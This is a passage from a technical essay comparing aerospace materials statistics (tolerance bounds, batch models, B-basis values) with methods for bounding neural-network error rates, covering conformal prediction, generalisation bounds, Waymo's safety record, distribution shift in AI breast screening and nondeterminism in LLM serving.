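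Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, tested networks that locate the four corners of a runway in an image. On 1,261 validation images, three versions of their design had mean errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels. A mean is a poor guide to the worst errors, but if the images were independent, one could be 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of such images would have errors no larger than the seventh-largest error observed. The networks also estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, assuming normally distributed errors. In the version the team examined most closely, the estimated standard deviations were about 20 percent too small to match the errors fully, and the team suggests enlarging them for safety-critical use.

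Airbus and the Technical University of Madrid found that assuming a distribution can be dangerous. *Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that predicts reserve factors for parts of an aircraft's fuselage. These are scores from 0 to 5 for six kinds of structural failure, such as buckling, and a low score means that failure is likely. The network takes 26 inputs, mostly loads and details of the manoeuvre, and is meant to replace slower calculations. On about a million test cases, its predictions for one kind of failure had an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be a perfect match with the true values.

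But the errors were far from normally distributed. Most were tiny and a few were very large, including some where the network rated the structure as safer than it was. A fitted normal distribution underestimated how often large errors occur, and a fitted Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, greatly overestimated it. A bound of the form x̄ − k·s would be unreliable for these errors, even with a million tests to estimate x̄ and s.

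Lacasa and colleagues measure the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the observed errors on one set of cases, use them to put an interval around each new prediction, and check the intervals on another set. The intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 94.6 to 95.4 percent. This agreement is good, but because the confidence interval extends below 95 percent, the result does not show with high confidence that at least 95 percent of predictions are covered. A stricter option in the paper uses the outer confidence limits of the two percentiles, which comes closer to a tolerance bound.

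The average also doesn't show how the errors differ within the aircraft. They were much more scattered near four of the stringers, the stiffeners that run along the fuselage, than elsewhere. The team therefore calculates further intervals that depend on the loads and on the predicted score. It suggests using the intersection of all the intervals and calls this the most conservative choice. But the union would be the conservative choice, because the intersection can't be wider than any of the intervals and so covers the true value less often than each of them does.

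### Conformal prediction

Machine-learning researchers have developed a similar technique, conformal prediction, which puts an interval or a set of possible answers around each output. In its simplest form, the developer runs a trained network on calibration inputs that the network has not seen and ranks the errors by size. To cover 90 percent of later cases using 1,000 calibration inputs, the developer takes the 901st smallest error, q, and reports each later prediction as the output plus or minus q. If the next input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls within q is 901/1,001, or just over 90 percent.

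The guarantee needs no assumption about the distribution or about how the network works, but it is weaker than a tolerance bound. The 90 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and the developer has only one of them. According to a theorem given by Mendizábal Sanz, the fraction of the population below the r-th smallest of n results varies from sample to sample, following a beta distribution with parameters r and n − r + 1. For r = 901 and n = 1,000, its mean is 90.0 percent and its standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points. Nearly half of all calibration sets therefore give coverage below 90 percent, and about one in twenty gives coverage below 88.5 percent.

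In the materials handbook's terms, the usual conformal interval has a content of 90 percent on average, but only about 50 percent confidence of reaching that content. It resembles a B-basis value calculated by estimating the tenth percentile without subtracting a margin for sample size. A stricter cut-off raises the confidence but makes the intervals slightly wider. With 1,000 calibration inputs, setting the cut-off at the 916th smallest error covers at least 90 percent of the population with 95 percent confidence.

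Risk-controlling prediction sets include this confidence from the start. Suppose a network draws a box around the runway, and the developer can enlarge every box by a margin. A larger margin never increases the number of misses, which are images in which part of the runway lies outside the box. For each margin, the developer counts the misses on the calibration images and calculates an upper confidence bound on the miss rate. The developer then uses the smallest margin for which this bound, and the bound for every larger margin, is within the target. With 1,000 images and a target of 1 percent, the Clopper–Pearson formula permits four misses, whereas ordinary conformal prediction would permit nine. The method also works for graded losses, such as the fraction of the runway outside the box, with a different formula for the bound.

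### Generalisation bounds and reused test sets

Aviation authorities have met the same mathematics under the name of generalisation, which means a network's performance on inputs that it did not see in training. A generalisation bound limits the difference between the error rate on a data set and the true error rate. For a fixed network and η independent test inputs, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality:

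Pr( |true rate − measured rate| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2ηε²).

Pai applies Hoeffding's inequality to a network that detects "No Entry" signs at airports. The test needs 26,393 independent images to ensure at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by more than 0.012. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for any error rate. For a true rate near 10 percent, a normal approximation, one of the alternatives Pai mentions, gives about 6,800 images.

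The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss flight-software company, included generalisation bounds in the approval process. Their second joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), describes a development process in which engineers select one network using training and validation data, then evaluate it on a separate test set. The safety assessment of the whole system uses the resulting performance guarantee and the failures found. The guarantee applies only to inputs like those in the test set, so a monitor has to check incoming data during flight. Engineers also have to show that the guarantee still holds after they convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, because conversion can change its outputs.

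The process keeps the test set separate because Hoeffding's inequality assumes that nobody used the test data to choose the network. If developers choose among M networks with the same data, the bound has to hold for all of them at once, and the required number of inputs becomes

η ≥ [ ln(2/δ) + ln M ] / (2ε²),

where δ is the permitted probability of a larger difference. Comparing 20 finished networks on the test set would raise Pai's 26,393 images to about 36,800, which is affordable. But training chooses among all possible settings of the weights. A small network with a million weights of 32 bits each has so many settings that this formula would demand about 77 billion images. Sharper bounds exist, but the difference explains why a few thousand fresh test images can tell an authority more than millions of training images. Pai suggests using the original formula to size the training set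 too, which isn't justified, because the network has been fitted to those images.

Cima and colleagues allow several networks to be evaluated on the test set only under careful control because, as with repeated reactor calculations, repeated attempts can produce a pass by luck. If a developer tries 20 inadequate networks, each on fresh data with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

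### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would destroy the aircraft to about one in a billion per flight hour. Under the zero-failure rule, showing a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per trial takes about 3 billion trials without a failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long ordinary software would have to run before a failure could be expected. If a system has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours, a single copy would have to run for 1.14 million years to reach its first expected failure. Running 10,000 copies together would reduce this to 114 years.

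Correcting errors during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which testers removed errors from a program one at a time. The failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 over the first six corrections. At ten inputs a second, the flight target requires a failure probability per input of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Even if the trend continued to that level, the testers would have to remove 23 errors, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

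Butler and Finelli considered an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the whole test lasts 1.3 years. They saw little use for this in flight control, which takes at least ten inputs a second, and noted that checking each answer also takes time. A network that analyses single images at 1,000 a second can process 3 billion in 35 days. The difficulty is finding 3 billion independent images with known correct answers.

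Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by a different method. Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, and an observer who knows nothing else considers all failure rates equally plausible beforehand. By Bayes' theorem, the observer should then give the system an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. A record of failure-free operation therefore supports predictions about a period of similar length, but is weak evidence about one a thousand times longer. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest".

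Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Because quantification is not always practical, standards are unlikely to require it, and developers who only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### What 270 million driverless miles can show

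Driverless cars now provide a real example of testing on this scale. RAND, a US research organisation, calculated in 2016 that autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The figure comes from the zero-failure rule, which here divides 3 by the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles.

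Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in US cities, had nearly reached this distance by June 2026, with more than 270 million driverless miles according to its own safety analysis, which Fortune reported that November. If no deaths had occurred in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate in RAND's calculation. One death would raise the bound to 1.76, and two would raise it to 2.33. RAND's human rate includes every death, whoever caused the crash, so a fair comparison must count Waymo's the same way. Even with no deaths, the record would show only that the cars are about as safe as people in this respect. To show that their death rate is 80 percent lower, Waymo would need about 1.4 billion miles without a death.

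The record provides much more evidence about injuries, which are far more common than deaths. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This makes a low death rate plausible, but only on the assumption that the cars avoid fatal crashes about as well as they avoid less serious ones. 270 million miles are too few to test this.

The comparison also depends on choosing human drivers who face similar roads and traffic. Waymo changed its software during those miles, so the record covers a series of systems. Anyone who applies the whole record to the latest version assumes that the updates did not make the cars more dangerous.

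### Smaller targets for components

Testing cannot practically demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, but a learned component seldom has to meet the target for the whole aircraft. In the analysis by Durand and colleagues, a wrong pitch angle is catastrophic and may occur at most once in a billion approaches. The limit for failing to detect the runway is looser, at 10⁻⁴, because the aircraft also has satellite navigation and radio guidance, and other software checks the detector's output for consistency.

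Meeting a target of 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Xwing's cargo airline operated more than 400 flights a week, so cameras on its aircraft could record that many approaches in about a year and a half. Someone would still have to label the images. The less strict target is also justified only if the other equipment works when the detector fails.

Pai shows how a target can become easier still inside a component. The sign detector belongs to a system that warns pilots when they are about to taxi into a prohibited area. Since the pilots are also looking out for the signs, a missed warning is a minor failure, and the target for the component is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system accepts the detection if at least six of them show it. If the network misses the sign in 10 percent of images, independently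 each time, the chance of seven or more misses is

Σ C(12, i) · 0.1^i · 0.9^(12−i), summed from i = 7 to 12,

which is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and comfortably meets the target. So a network that is wrong on one image in ten would be good enough, and a few hundred independent images could show whether a network clearly better than that meets the requirement.

But successive video frames are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. If the network missed a sign in all 12 images whenever glare made it miss the sign in one, the component would fail on 10 percent of signs. Pai uses independence only to set the requirement and says that engineers must verify the component on realistic sequences. They can avoid assuming that frames are independent by treating each complete approach to a sign as one trial. The zero-failure rule would then require about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed warning.

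## Which population the test sample represents

A tolerance bound holds only for the population the testers sampled. MIL-HDBK-17-1F's *Statistical Methods* defines a population as the set of measurements about which engineers want to draw conclusions. The material's specification and production process keep later deliveries within that population. The FAA's 2003 circular says makers should use specifications and processes that the agency accepts. When a specification sets an S-basis value, the buyer tests samples of incoming material and rejects the material if any property falls below the minimum.

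A developer has much less control over a neural network's inputs than a manufacturer has over its raw materials. Weather, other traffic and camera makers determine what the network receives in service, and the developer can't inspect those inputs in advance. The closest equivalent to rejecting a bad roll of carbon fibre is switching the network off when its inputs leave the approved range.

### What counts as a right answer

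The handbook's warning about measuring the wrong property applies more strongly to networks. People rarely dispute the stress at which a specimen broke, but a network's testers have to decide what counts as a correct answer, and their decision can change the score far more than sampling error does.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's system for reading breast X-rays on the screening images of 115,973 women in England. The system flagged 91 percent of the cancers that doctors had found at that screening. When the team also counted cancers found during the next 39 months, the figure fell to 54 percent, although the system's outputs were the same. The first human reader found only 44 percent under this stricter definition. An authority that saw the 91 percent figure without the definition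 could badly misjudge how many cancers the system misses.

A test can also measure something other than reliability. Researchers often test robustness, meaning that small changes to an image leave the network's answer unchanged. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, point out that a classifier that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly robust but useless, so they count an answer as a success only if it is both stable and correct.

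### One network or many

Two populations are easy to confuse when testing a neural network. One is the inputs that a single frozen network will receive. The other is the networks that the same training recipe could produce, since runs with the same data and code can give different weights.

Testing one network on 10,000 images gives a sample of 10,000 inputs but only one network. The resulting bound applies only to that network, not to others trained with the same recipe. Training 100 networks and testing them all on the same 50 images shows how much the recipe's results vary but covers few inputs. The distinction hardly arises with composites, because every coupon is a new piece of material. For networks, the variation between training runs matters when the developer retrains.

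Suppose a thousand aircraft each have a composite panel, and 1 percent of such panels are weaker than the design value. About ten of the aircraft have a weak panel. Now suppose the same aircraft carry copies of a network that fails on 1 percent of landings. The copies are identical, so any flaw in the network is present in all thousand aircraft.

Failures can occur together. If a thousand aircraft each land once a day and the network fails only in a kind of glare that covers the whole region on one day in a hundred, there are no failures on 99 days and a thousand on the other, an average of ten a day. A tester who collected images on 30 randomly chosen days would have a 74 percent chance of never seeing the glare, however many images they collected each day.

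Identical copies of a network also have an advantage. The whole fleet's service record is evidence about one network, so when a fault appears on one aircraft, the operators of all the others can learn from it. With materials, a weak panel is evidence about its own batch at most.

### Premium selection and the best of twenty networks

Premium selection under clause (e) adds nothing for copies of one network, because testing one copy tests them all. If a developer trains many different networks, tests each one and installs the best, this selection biases the bound, even though it looks like premium selection.

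Suppose a recipe produces networks with an average error rate of 2 percent, and that their true rates differ with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The developer tests 20 of them on 1,000 images. Chance adds an error to each measured rate with a standard deviation of about 0.44 points, more than twice that of the real differences. If the networks err independently of one another, the one with the fewest errors will typically make about 11, for a measured rate of 1.1 percent and a 95 percent Clopper–Pearson upper bound of about 1.8 percent. But its true error rate will average about 1.85 percent, so the bound will be too low about half the time.

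Most of the winner's apparent superiority is luck. If the networks tend to miss the same images, luck affects them all alike and the bias is smaller. Testing on more images also reduces the bias. With 100,000 images, about 95 percent of the winner's apparent advantage would be real. Premium selection works for materials because the measurement error in a strength test is normally much smaller than the scatter between items.

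The developer can still install the winner, but has to calculate the bound from images that were not used to choose it. On 1,000 fresh images the winner would make about 18 or 19 errors, which gives an upper bound of roughly 2.7 percent. This is higher than 1.8 percent, but it has the stated confidence.

### Covering the operating domain

A network's operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which it may work, is the closest equivalent to a material specification. EASA expects applicants to show that their test data cover the whole domain. It doesn't specify how to measure coverage, but researchers at the German Aerospace Center have proposed a method.

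Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, applied it to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe each encounter: the difference in altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous advice. Dividing each variable into intervals gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 combinations, or about 55 million boxes.

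The team reduced this number in two steps. It first fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000 boxes. It then removed encounters that it judged could not lead to a collision. An aircraft that can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute can close only a limited gap in the time available, so the largest relevant altitude difference, with τ seconds left, is

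h = min(1500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet,

where 100 feet is the separation that counts as a near-collision and 1,500 feet is the edge of the domain. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 boxes.

The existing test data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these boxes, or 2.6 percent. The low figure is unsurprising because the researchers had not designed the earlier simulations for coverage, but it shows that the size of a data set is a poor guide to its range. The method also lists the empty boxes, which engineers can use to write new test scenarios.

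The reduction that Stefani and colleagues describe as conservative is conservative only under restrictive assumptions. The first step removed 99.7 percent of the boxes by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and ignoring the previous advice. The result therefore does not cover encounters in which the other aircraft climbs or descends, or any effect of earlier advice on the network's response. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is also questionable. If the pilot's aircraft is below the other and descending, it is safe for now, but the network could wrongly tell the pilot to climb, and tests that exclude such encounters would miss that error.

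A box counts as covered once a single scenario falls inside it, whatever the network does there. The team acknowledges that coverage shows only that someone tested the region, not that the network is safe in it. Even if the network gives the right advice, one success gives 95 percent confidence only that the failure probability in that box is at most 95 percent. Lowering that bound to 5 percent requires 59 independent successes per box, or 4.5 million scenarios in all. A simulator could run that many for VerticalCAS, but ten variables of 100 intervals each would give 10²⁰ boxes, too many for any simulator to visit even once.

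### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

Covering every condition is different from testing conditions in the right proportions. Software engineers call those proportions the operational profile: a probability distribution that describes how often each input occurs in use. It is the Pr(x) in the formula for a network's failure probability. If testers divide the domain into conditions, the formula becomes

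p = Σ (share of use in condition j) × (failure rate in condition j).

Suppose a runway detector fails on 0.1 percent of approaches in clear weather, 1 percent in rain and 10 percent in fog. Its overall failure rate depends heavily on the mix of weather conditions.

| Mixture of clear weather, rain and fog | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| Dry airport: 90%, 9%, 1% | 0.28% |
| Foggy airport: 60%, 20%, 20% | 2.26% |
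| Test set with equal numbers of each | 3.7% |

Each of these rates is correct for a different population. Testers who record results separately for each condition can recalculate the rate for a new airport without repeating the tests, provided that fog affects the camera the same way at different airports.

Checking the proportions is harder than counting boxes. In Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, the same group compared its simulation data with target distributions. For altitude difference, the data filled about 90 percent of 100 intervals. But most of the encounters were within 500 feet, while the target was spread over 2,800 feet in each direction. The team measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

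D = Σ P(x) · log[ P(x)/Q(x) ],

where P is the target share of interval x and Q is its share of the data. The divergence is zero for a perfect match, and the team treats 0.5 or more as a failure. Altitude scored 1.04.

The same altitude data rated "good" on a second measure, Cramér's V. The chi-squared test, which EASA's guidance mentions, could not settle such disagreements because, with so many rows, it rejected even a variable whose data matched the target almost perfectly. EASA sets no pass mark for any of these measures, so the team proposed its own. The targets came from expert judgement because real traffic data were not available for the study, so a mismatch could mean that the experts were wrong about the traffic. The team recommends using real-world data where they exist, then reference simulations, and assumptions only if neither is available.

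Images make the profile even harder to write down, because each pixel is a variable. Dong and colleagues estimate it from images collected in operation. The number of possible images makes it hard to describe the profile or cover every region, but does not change how many random draws the bound requires. If testers can draw images at random from actual use, 299 correct answers show an error rate below 1 percent whether an image has a hundred pixels or ten million. Dong and colleagues suggest that classical statistics would need very large samples because there are so many possible images, but their reason does not support this.

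### When inputs change after the test

The breast-screening study shows what can happen when a system is used on a population that differs from the test population. On the 115,973 earlier cases, most of them from 2015 and 2016, the Google system met the team's test criteria. It found more cancers than the first human reader, and its rate of correctly clearing healthy women was within the permitted margin. It would have recalled 6.5 percent of women for further examination, compared with 5.5 percent for the human reader. The 95 percent confidence interval for the system's recall rate was narrow, from 6.4 to 6.7 percent.

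Kelly and colleagues then ran the system at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24, without using its output in anyone's care. After about two weeks, its recall rates at the two services running these sites were 11.3 and 12.3 percent, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human readers. The narrow confidence interval had not indicated this problem, because it measured only the error from sampling the old population.

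One cause was the X-ray equipment. The earlier data already showed a recall rate of 10.9 percent on a newer machine, the Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3 percent on its predecessor. But the newer machine supplied only 4 percent of the cases, so it barely affected the average. Kelly and colleagues also cite changes in the human readers' habits and in the mix of patients over the eight years between the data used to set the system's threshold and the trial.

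The system could still rank suspicious images above normal ones about as well as before, but its threshold, the score above which it recommends a recall, no longer suited the new images. The team raised the threshold, and the recall rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent. The first service then just met the team's target of no more than two percentage points above the human reader, but the second was still more than five points above. In clinical use, such an increase would mean many unnecessary examinations.

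It is hard to predict whether a change of equipment will improve or worsen a model's performance. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* (Cai, Golatta and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of the same 385 patients with old and updated ultrasound software, so differences between patients cannot explain the changes in performance. The study scored three models by how often each would rank a malignant lesion above a benign one. With the updated software, two improved, from 90 to 94 percent and from 87 to 93 percent, and the third fell from 89 to 85 percent. These were simpler statistical models, not deep networks, but they also depended on an instrument that someone else could update.

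Hospitals can watch for such changes. The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, uses 17 of its own image-analysis algorithms. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes alerts that go off when a new scanner model appears or a measured value leaves its previous range. These alerts resemble the inspection of incoming material. An alert for new models could still have missed the London problem, because the newer X-ray machine was already in the earlier data and only its share had to grow. The clinic also compares whole distributions each week, which is better suited to finding such a change.

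### Inputs without a list of variables

The strongest objection to applying the second premise to networks is that images and text vary in more ways than any finite list can cover. A specification for a material can list the fibre, the resin and the curing conditions. A specification for runway images can list fog, sun angle and distance, but two images that match on every listed variable may still differ in tyre marks, fresh paint or a shadow, any of which could affect the network. Composites also have unlisted variables, but their makers control many of them by keeping the same suppliers, machines and process, which no developer can do for the view from a cockpit.

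Research for EASA supports the objection. In *MLEAP*, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues tried methods for judging whether data sets were complete and representative. They concluded in 2024 that all the methods gave "fuzzy" information and still needed expert analysis. Their experiments on numerical representations of speech gave no helpful results.

The objection is much weaker for narrow functions with measured inputs. One of the project's test cases was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, in which a network replaces large tables of advice. The inputs are a few physical quantities with known limits, and the tables give the right answer at every listed point, so engineers can check every entry instead of a sample. Between entries, they can sometimes prove that the network behaves correctly throughout a region. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), researchers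 used one proof tool to verify ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks, but a later comparison of such tools found none that was both complete and able to handle large networks.

Camera-based landing systems fall between materials and chatbots in how far a developer can restrict the conditions of use. The developer can fix the camera, its software and the list of permitted runways, which holds some unlisted variables constant, and can sample the rest by recording real approaches. That sample remains valid only while the runways and their surroundings look much as they did during the recordings. A developer can't place comparable restrictions on a chatbot that accepts any text from any user.

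## Batch variability and requalification after a change

Most of the bounds described so far assume independent test results. Compos test results often aren't independent, because coupons from one production run share the same fibre, resin and cure, and so tend to have similar strengths. Materials engineers have a standard way to account for this dependence, and a related procedure for deciding whether a material keeps its design values after a change of factory or process. Network developers face both problems, because their test images come in groups and they often retrain their networks.

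### The batch model

MIL-HDBK-17-1F describes the strength of each coupon as a sum of three parts:

x_ij = μ + b_i + e_ij.

Here μ is the average over all the batches that the maker could ever produce, b_i is a shift shared by every coupon from batch i, and e_ij is the remaining scatter of coupon j. The model assumes that the shifts and the scatter are both normally distributed around zero, with variances σ_b² and σ_w². The correlation between two coupons from the same batch is then

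ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

If ρ is 0, a coupon's strength does not depend on its batch. If ρ is 1, every coupon in a batch has the same strength, so testing a second one adds no information.

The shift is a random effect, so nobody can predict its value for the next batch. Temperature is a fixed effect, because heating the material to 180 °F should weaken it by about the same amount each time. Engineers can calculate a separate design value for each temperature, but a separate value for each tested batch would be useless, because the factory will build its parts from future batches. The design value therefore has to hold for a random coupon from a random future batch.

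Makers cure several coupons together as a panel, and panels from the same batch can also differ. If each batch supplies only one panel, the engineer cannot separate variation between panels from variation between batches, and will attribute both to the batch.

### Deciding whether to pool the batches

Engineers prefer to combine all the batches into one sample because the formulas are then simpler and the design value is usually higher. They use the k-sample Anderson–Darling test to decide whether the batches can be combined. The test compares whole distributions without assuming a particular shape.

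The analyst first screens each batch for outliers. In one of the handbook's examples this step catches a strength of 1444 that the laboratory had actually recorded as 144.4. The analyst then sorts the results from all k batches into one list. At each distinct value, the analyst finds the share of the whole sample that lies below it and the share of each batch that lies below it, counting ties as half. If the batches come from the same population, these shares should be similar all the way along the list. The statistic adds up the squared differences:

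ADK = (n − 1) / [n²(k − 1)] · Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ_j h_j (n·F_ij − n_i·H_j)² / [H_j(n − H_j) − n·h_j/4],

where n is the total number of coupons and n_i the number in batch i. For the j-th distinct value, h_j is how often it occurs, H_j is the count below it in the whole sample, and F_ij is the count below it in batch i. The denominator is smallest near the two ends of the list, which gives extra weight to differences among the weakest and strongest coupons.

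When the batches do not differ, ADK averages about 1. The analyst compares it with a critical value, set for the number and size of the batches so that ADK would exceed it only 5 percent of the time if there were no difference. The 30 measurements used earlier to compare the Weibull and normal distributions came from ten batches of three coupons. In the handbook's calculation, their ADK is 1.24 and the critical value is 1.37, so the analyst can pool the batches.

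The decision was close, and another standard test reverses it. An F-test, which compares only the batch means, gives a ratio of 2.7 for the same data, above its 5 percent limit of 2.4. The estimated ρ is about 0.36. Allowing for variation between batches would lower the normal B-basis value from 109.6 to about 107. Pooling did no harm here because the handbook's Weibull value, 104.4, is lower still. But passing the Anderson–Darling test did not show that the batches were alike.

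### When the batches differ

If the batches fail the test, the engineer uses analysis of variance. This method estimates the two kinds of variation separately, from two quantities called mean squares. With k batches of J coupons each, they are

MSB = J · Σ (batch mean − overall mean)² / (k − 1),

MSE = Σ (coupon − its batch mean)² / (n − k).

Without batch shifts, both would estimate the same variance, and their ratio u = MSB/MSE would be close to 1. The estimated standard deviation of a coupon from a future batch is

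S = √[ MSB/J + MSE·(J − 1)/J ],

and the design value is the overall mean minus T·S. The multiplier is

T = [ k₀ − k₁/√J + (k₁ − k₀)·√(u/(u + J − 1)) ] / (1 − 1/√J),

where k₀ is the ordinary multiplier for n coupons and k₁ is the ordinary multiplier for a sample of only k. When u is 1, T equals k₀, as if every coupon were independent. As u grows, T approaches k₁, as if the laboratory had tested one coupon per batch.

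The handbook applies this method to 31 tensile strengths from six batches, whose means range from 298 to 339. The Anderson-Darling statistic, ADK, is 2.45, which exceeds the limit of 1.56, so the batches cannot be pooled. The mean squares are 983 between batches and 134.8 within them, which gives an estimated standard deviation S of 17.3. The tolerance factor T is 2.56, between k₀ = 1.77 and k₁ = 3.01. With a mean of 316, the B-basis value is 316 − 2.56 × 17.3, or 272. Pooling the data would have given about 287.

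The penalty is much larger with few batches. cmstatr, a statistics package for composites data, reproduces an example from the 2012 handbook with 20 strength measurements from three batches. Pooling them would give a B-basis value of about 88, close to the strength of the weakest coupon, 87.3. Analysis of variance gives 63.2. Most of that drop occurs because three batches provide little information about how much future batches will vary. With only two batches, the method is useless according to the handbook, which recommends getting more batches. If engineers can't, and the two clearly differ, they calculate a value for each batch and temporarily use the lower one.

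### How many batches a programme needs

The cost of correlation follows from the variance of an average. Suppose a laboratory tests ñ coupons in batches of J, and each result has variance σ². Every coupon shares a covariance of ρσ² with the other J − 1 coupons in its batch and none with the rest, so

Var(mean) = (σ²/ñ) · [1 + (J − 1)ρ].

The mean of n independent coupons has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the handbook's sample-size rule:

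ñ = [(J − 1)ρ + 1] · n.

The rule is exact for the mean and approximate for a design value, which also depends on the estimated scatter. Since nobody knows ρ in advance, the handbook suggests planning with ρ = 1/2, which gives n(J + 1)/(2J) batches.

In the handbook's example, an engineer wants an A-basis value as repeatable as a B-basis value from five independent coupons. That takes three times as many coupons, so n is 15. With three coupons per batch, the rule gives 15 × 4/6 = 10 batches, or 30 coupons. Five coupons is a low standard, as the earlier example showed. Matching the repeatability of a B-basis value from 18 independent coupons would take 36 batches by the same rule.

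Dividing J by (J − 1)ρ + 1 gives the number of independent coupons that one batch is worth.

| Coupons tested from one batch | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Coupons from a single batch, however many the laboratory breaks, never give more information about the average than 1/ρ independent coupons would. At ρ = 0.5, a hundred coupons from one batch give slightly less information about the average than two coupons from different batches. They also give no information about σ_b, because estimating it requires comparing batches. Extra coupons therefore cannot replace a second batch, although they are much cheaper. The handbook makes one exception, allowing extra panels to replace extra batches if separately cured panels from one batch vary as much as panels from different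 batches.

### Training runs as batches

For a neural network, the most obvious equivalent of a production run is a training run. Runs of the same recipe differ because a random seed sets the starting weights and the order of training examples.

D'Amour and colleagues at Google measured the effect in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9 percent on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7 percent on coarsely pixelated versions of those images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The ordinary test results did not reveal how much the networks differed on images unlike those in training.

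Jordan (2023) found in *Calibrated Chaos* that even the small differences between runs on ordinary images come mostly from the limited size of the test set. Networks from repeated runs got different images wrong, but their error rates on the whole population of images were almost identical. Both results suggest that ρ depends on the test conditions. Runs perform almost equally well on inputs like the training data but can differ a lot on other inputs, so a developer who compares seeds only on the standard test set will underestimate the batch effect.

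With enough runs, the developer could calculate a design value for the recipe itself. For 50 runs, the B-basis multiplier is 1.65. If accuracy is normally distributed across seeds, the developer could be 95 percent confident that at least 90 percent of future networks would score above 75.7 percent on the ordinary images and above 15.7 percent on the pixelated ones. With only five runs and the same mean and scatter, the pixelated-image figure would fall to about 11.5 percent.

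Few developers can afford 50 runs of a large network. The handbook has a partial remedy for manufacturers with few batches. In its example, two makers of the same material have three and two batches, and their separate B-basis values are 52.8 and 34.6. If they assume equal scatter and pool their data to estimate it, while each keeps its own mean, the values rise to 59.4 and 71.9. A developer could similarly use earlier versions of a network to estimate the scatter between seeds, but would need to check the assumption of equal scatter, especially after a change in the network's size or training data.

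None of this changes the bound for a network that is already frozen, but it matters when the developer retrains.

### Hardware and serving software as batches

Identical weights do not guarantee identical outputs. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a language model the same prompt 1,000 times with random word choice switched off and received 80 different answers.

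The cause was the server's workload. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together, and how many it groups depends on traffic. The size of the group can change the order in which the chip adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order gives a slightly different total, and occasionally this changes the next word. After the team rewrote the operations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

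Rounding usually causes small differences, but errors in the serving software can cause large ones. Anthropic, which runs its Claude models on three families of chips, described three such errors in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). One error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for longer texts. It affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. Users sent to a wrong server once were likely to be sent there again, so the poor answers were concentrated among them. Anthropic's evaluations did not clearly show the decline that users were reporting.

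This closely resembles a batch shift. Everyone who used a misconfigured server got worse results, and no number of tests on a correctly configured server would have revealed the problem. So the earlier statement that testing one copy of a network tests them all holds only for copies that run on the same hardware with the same software.

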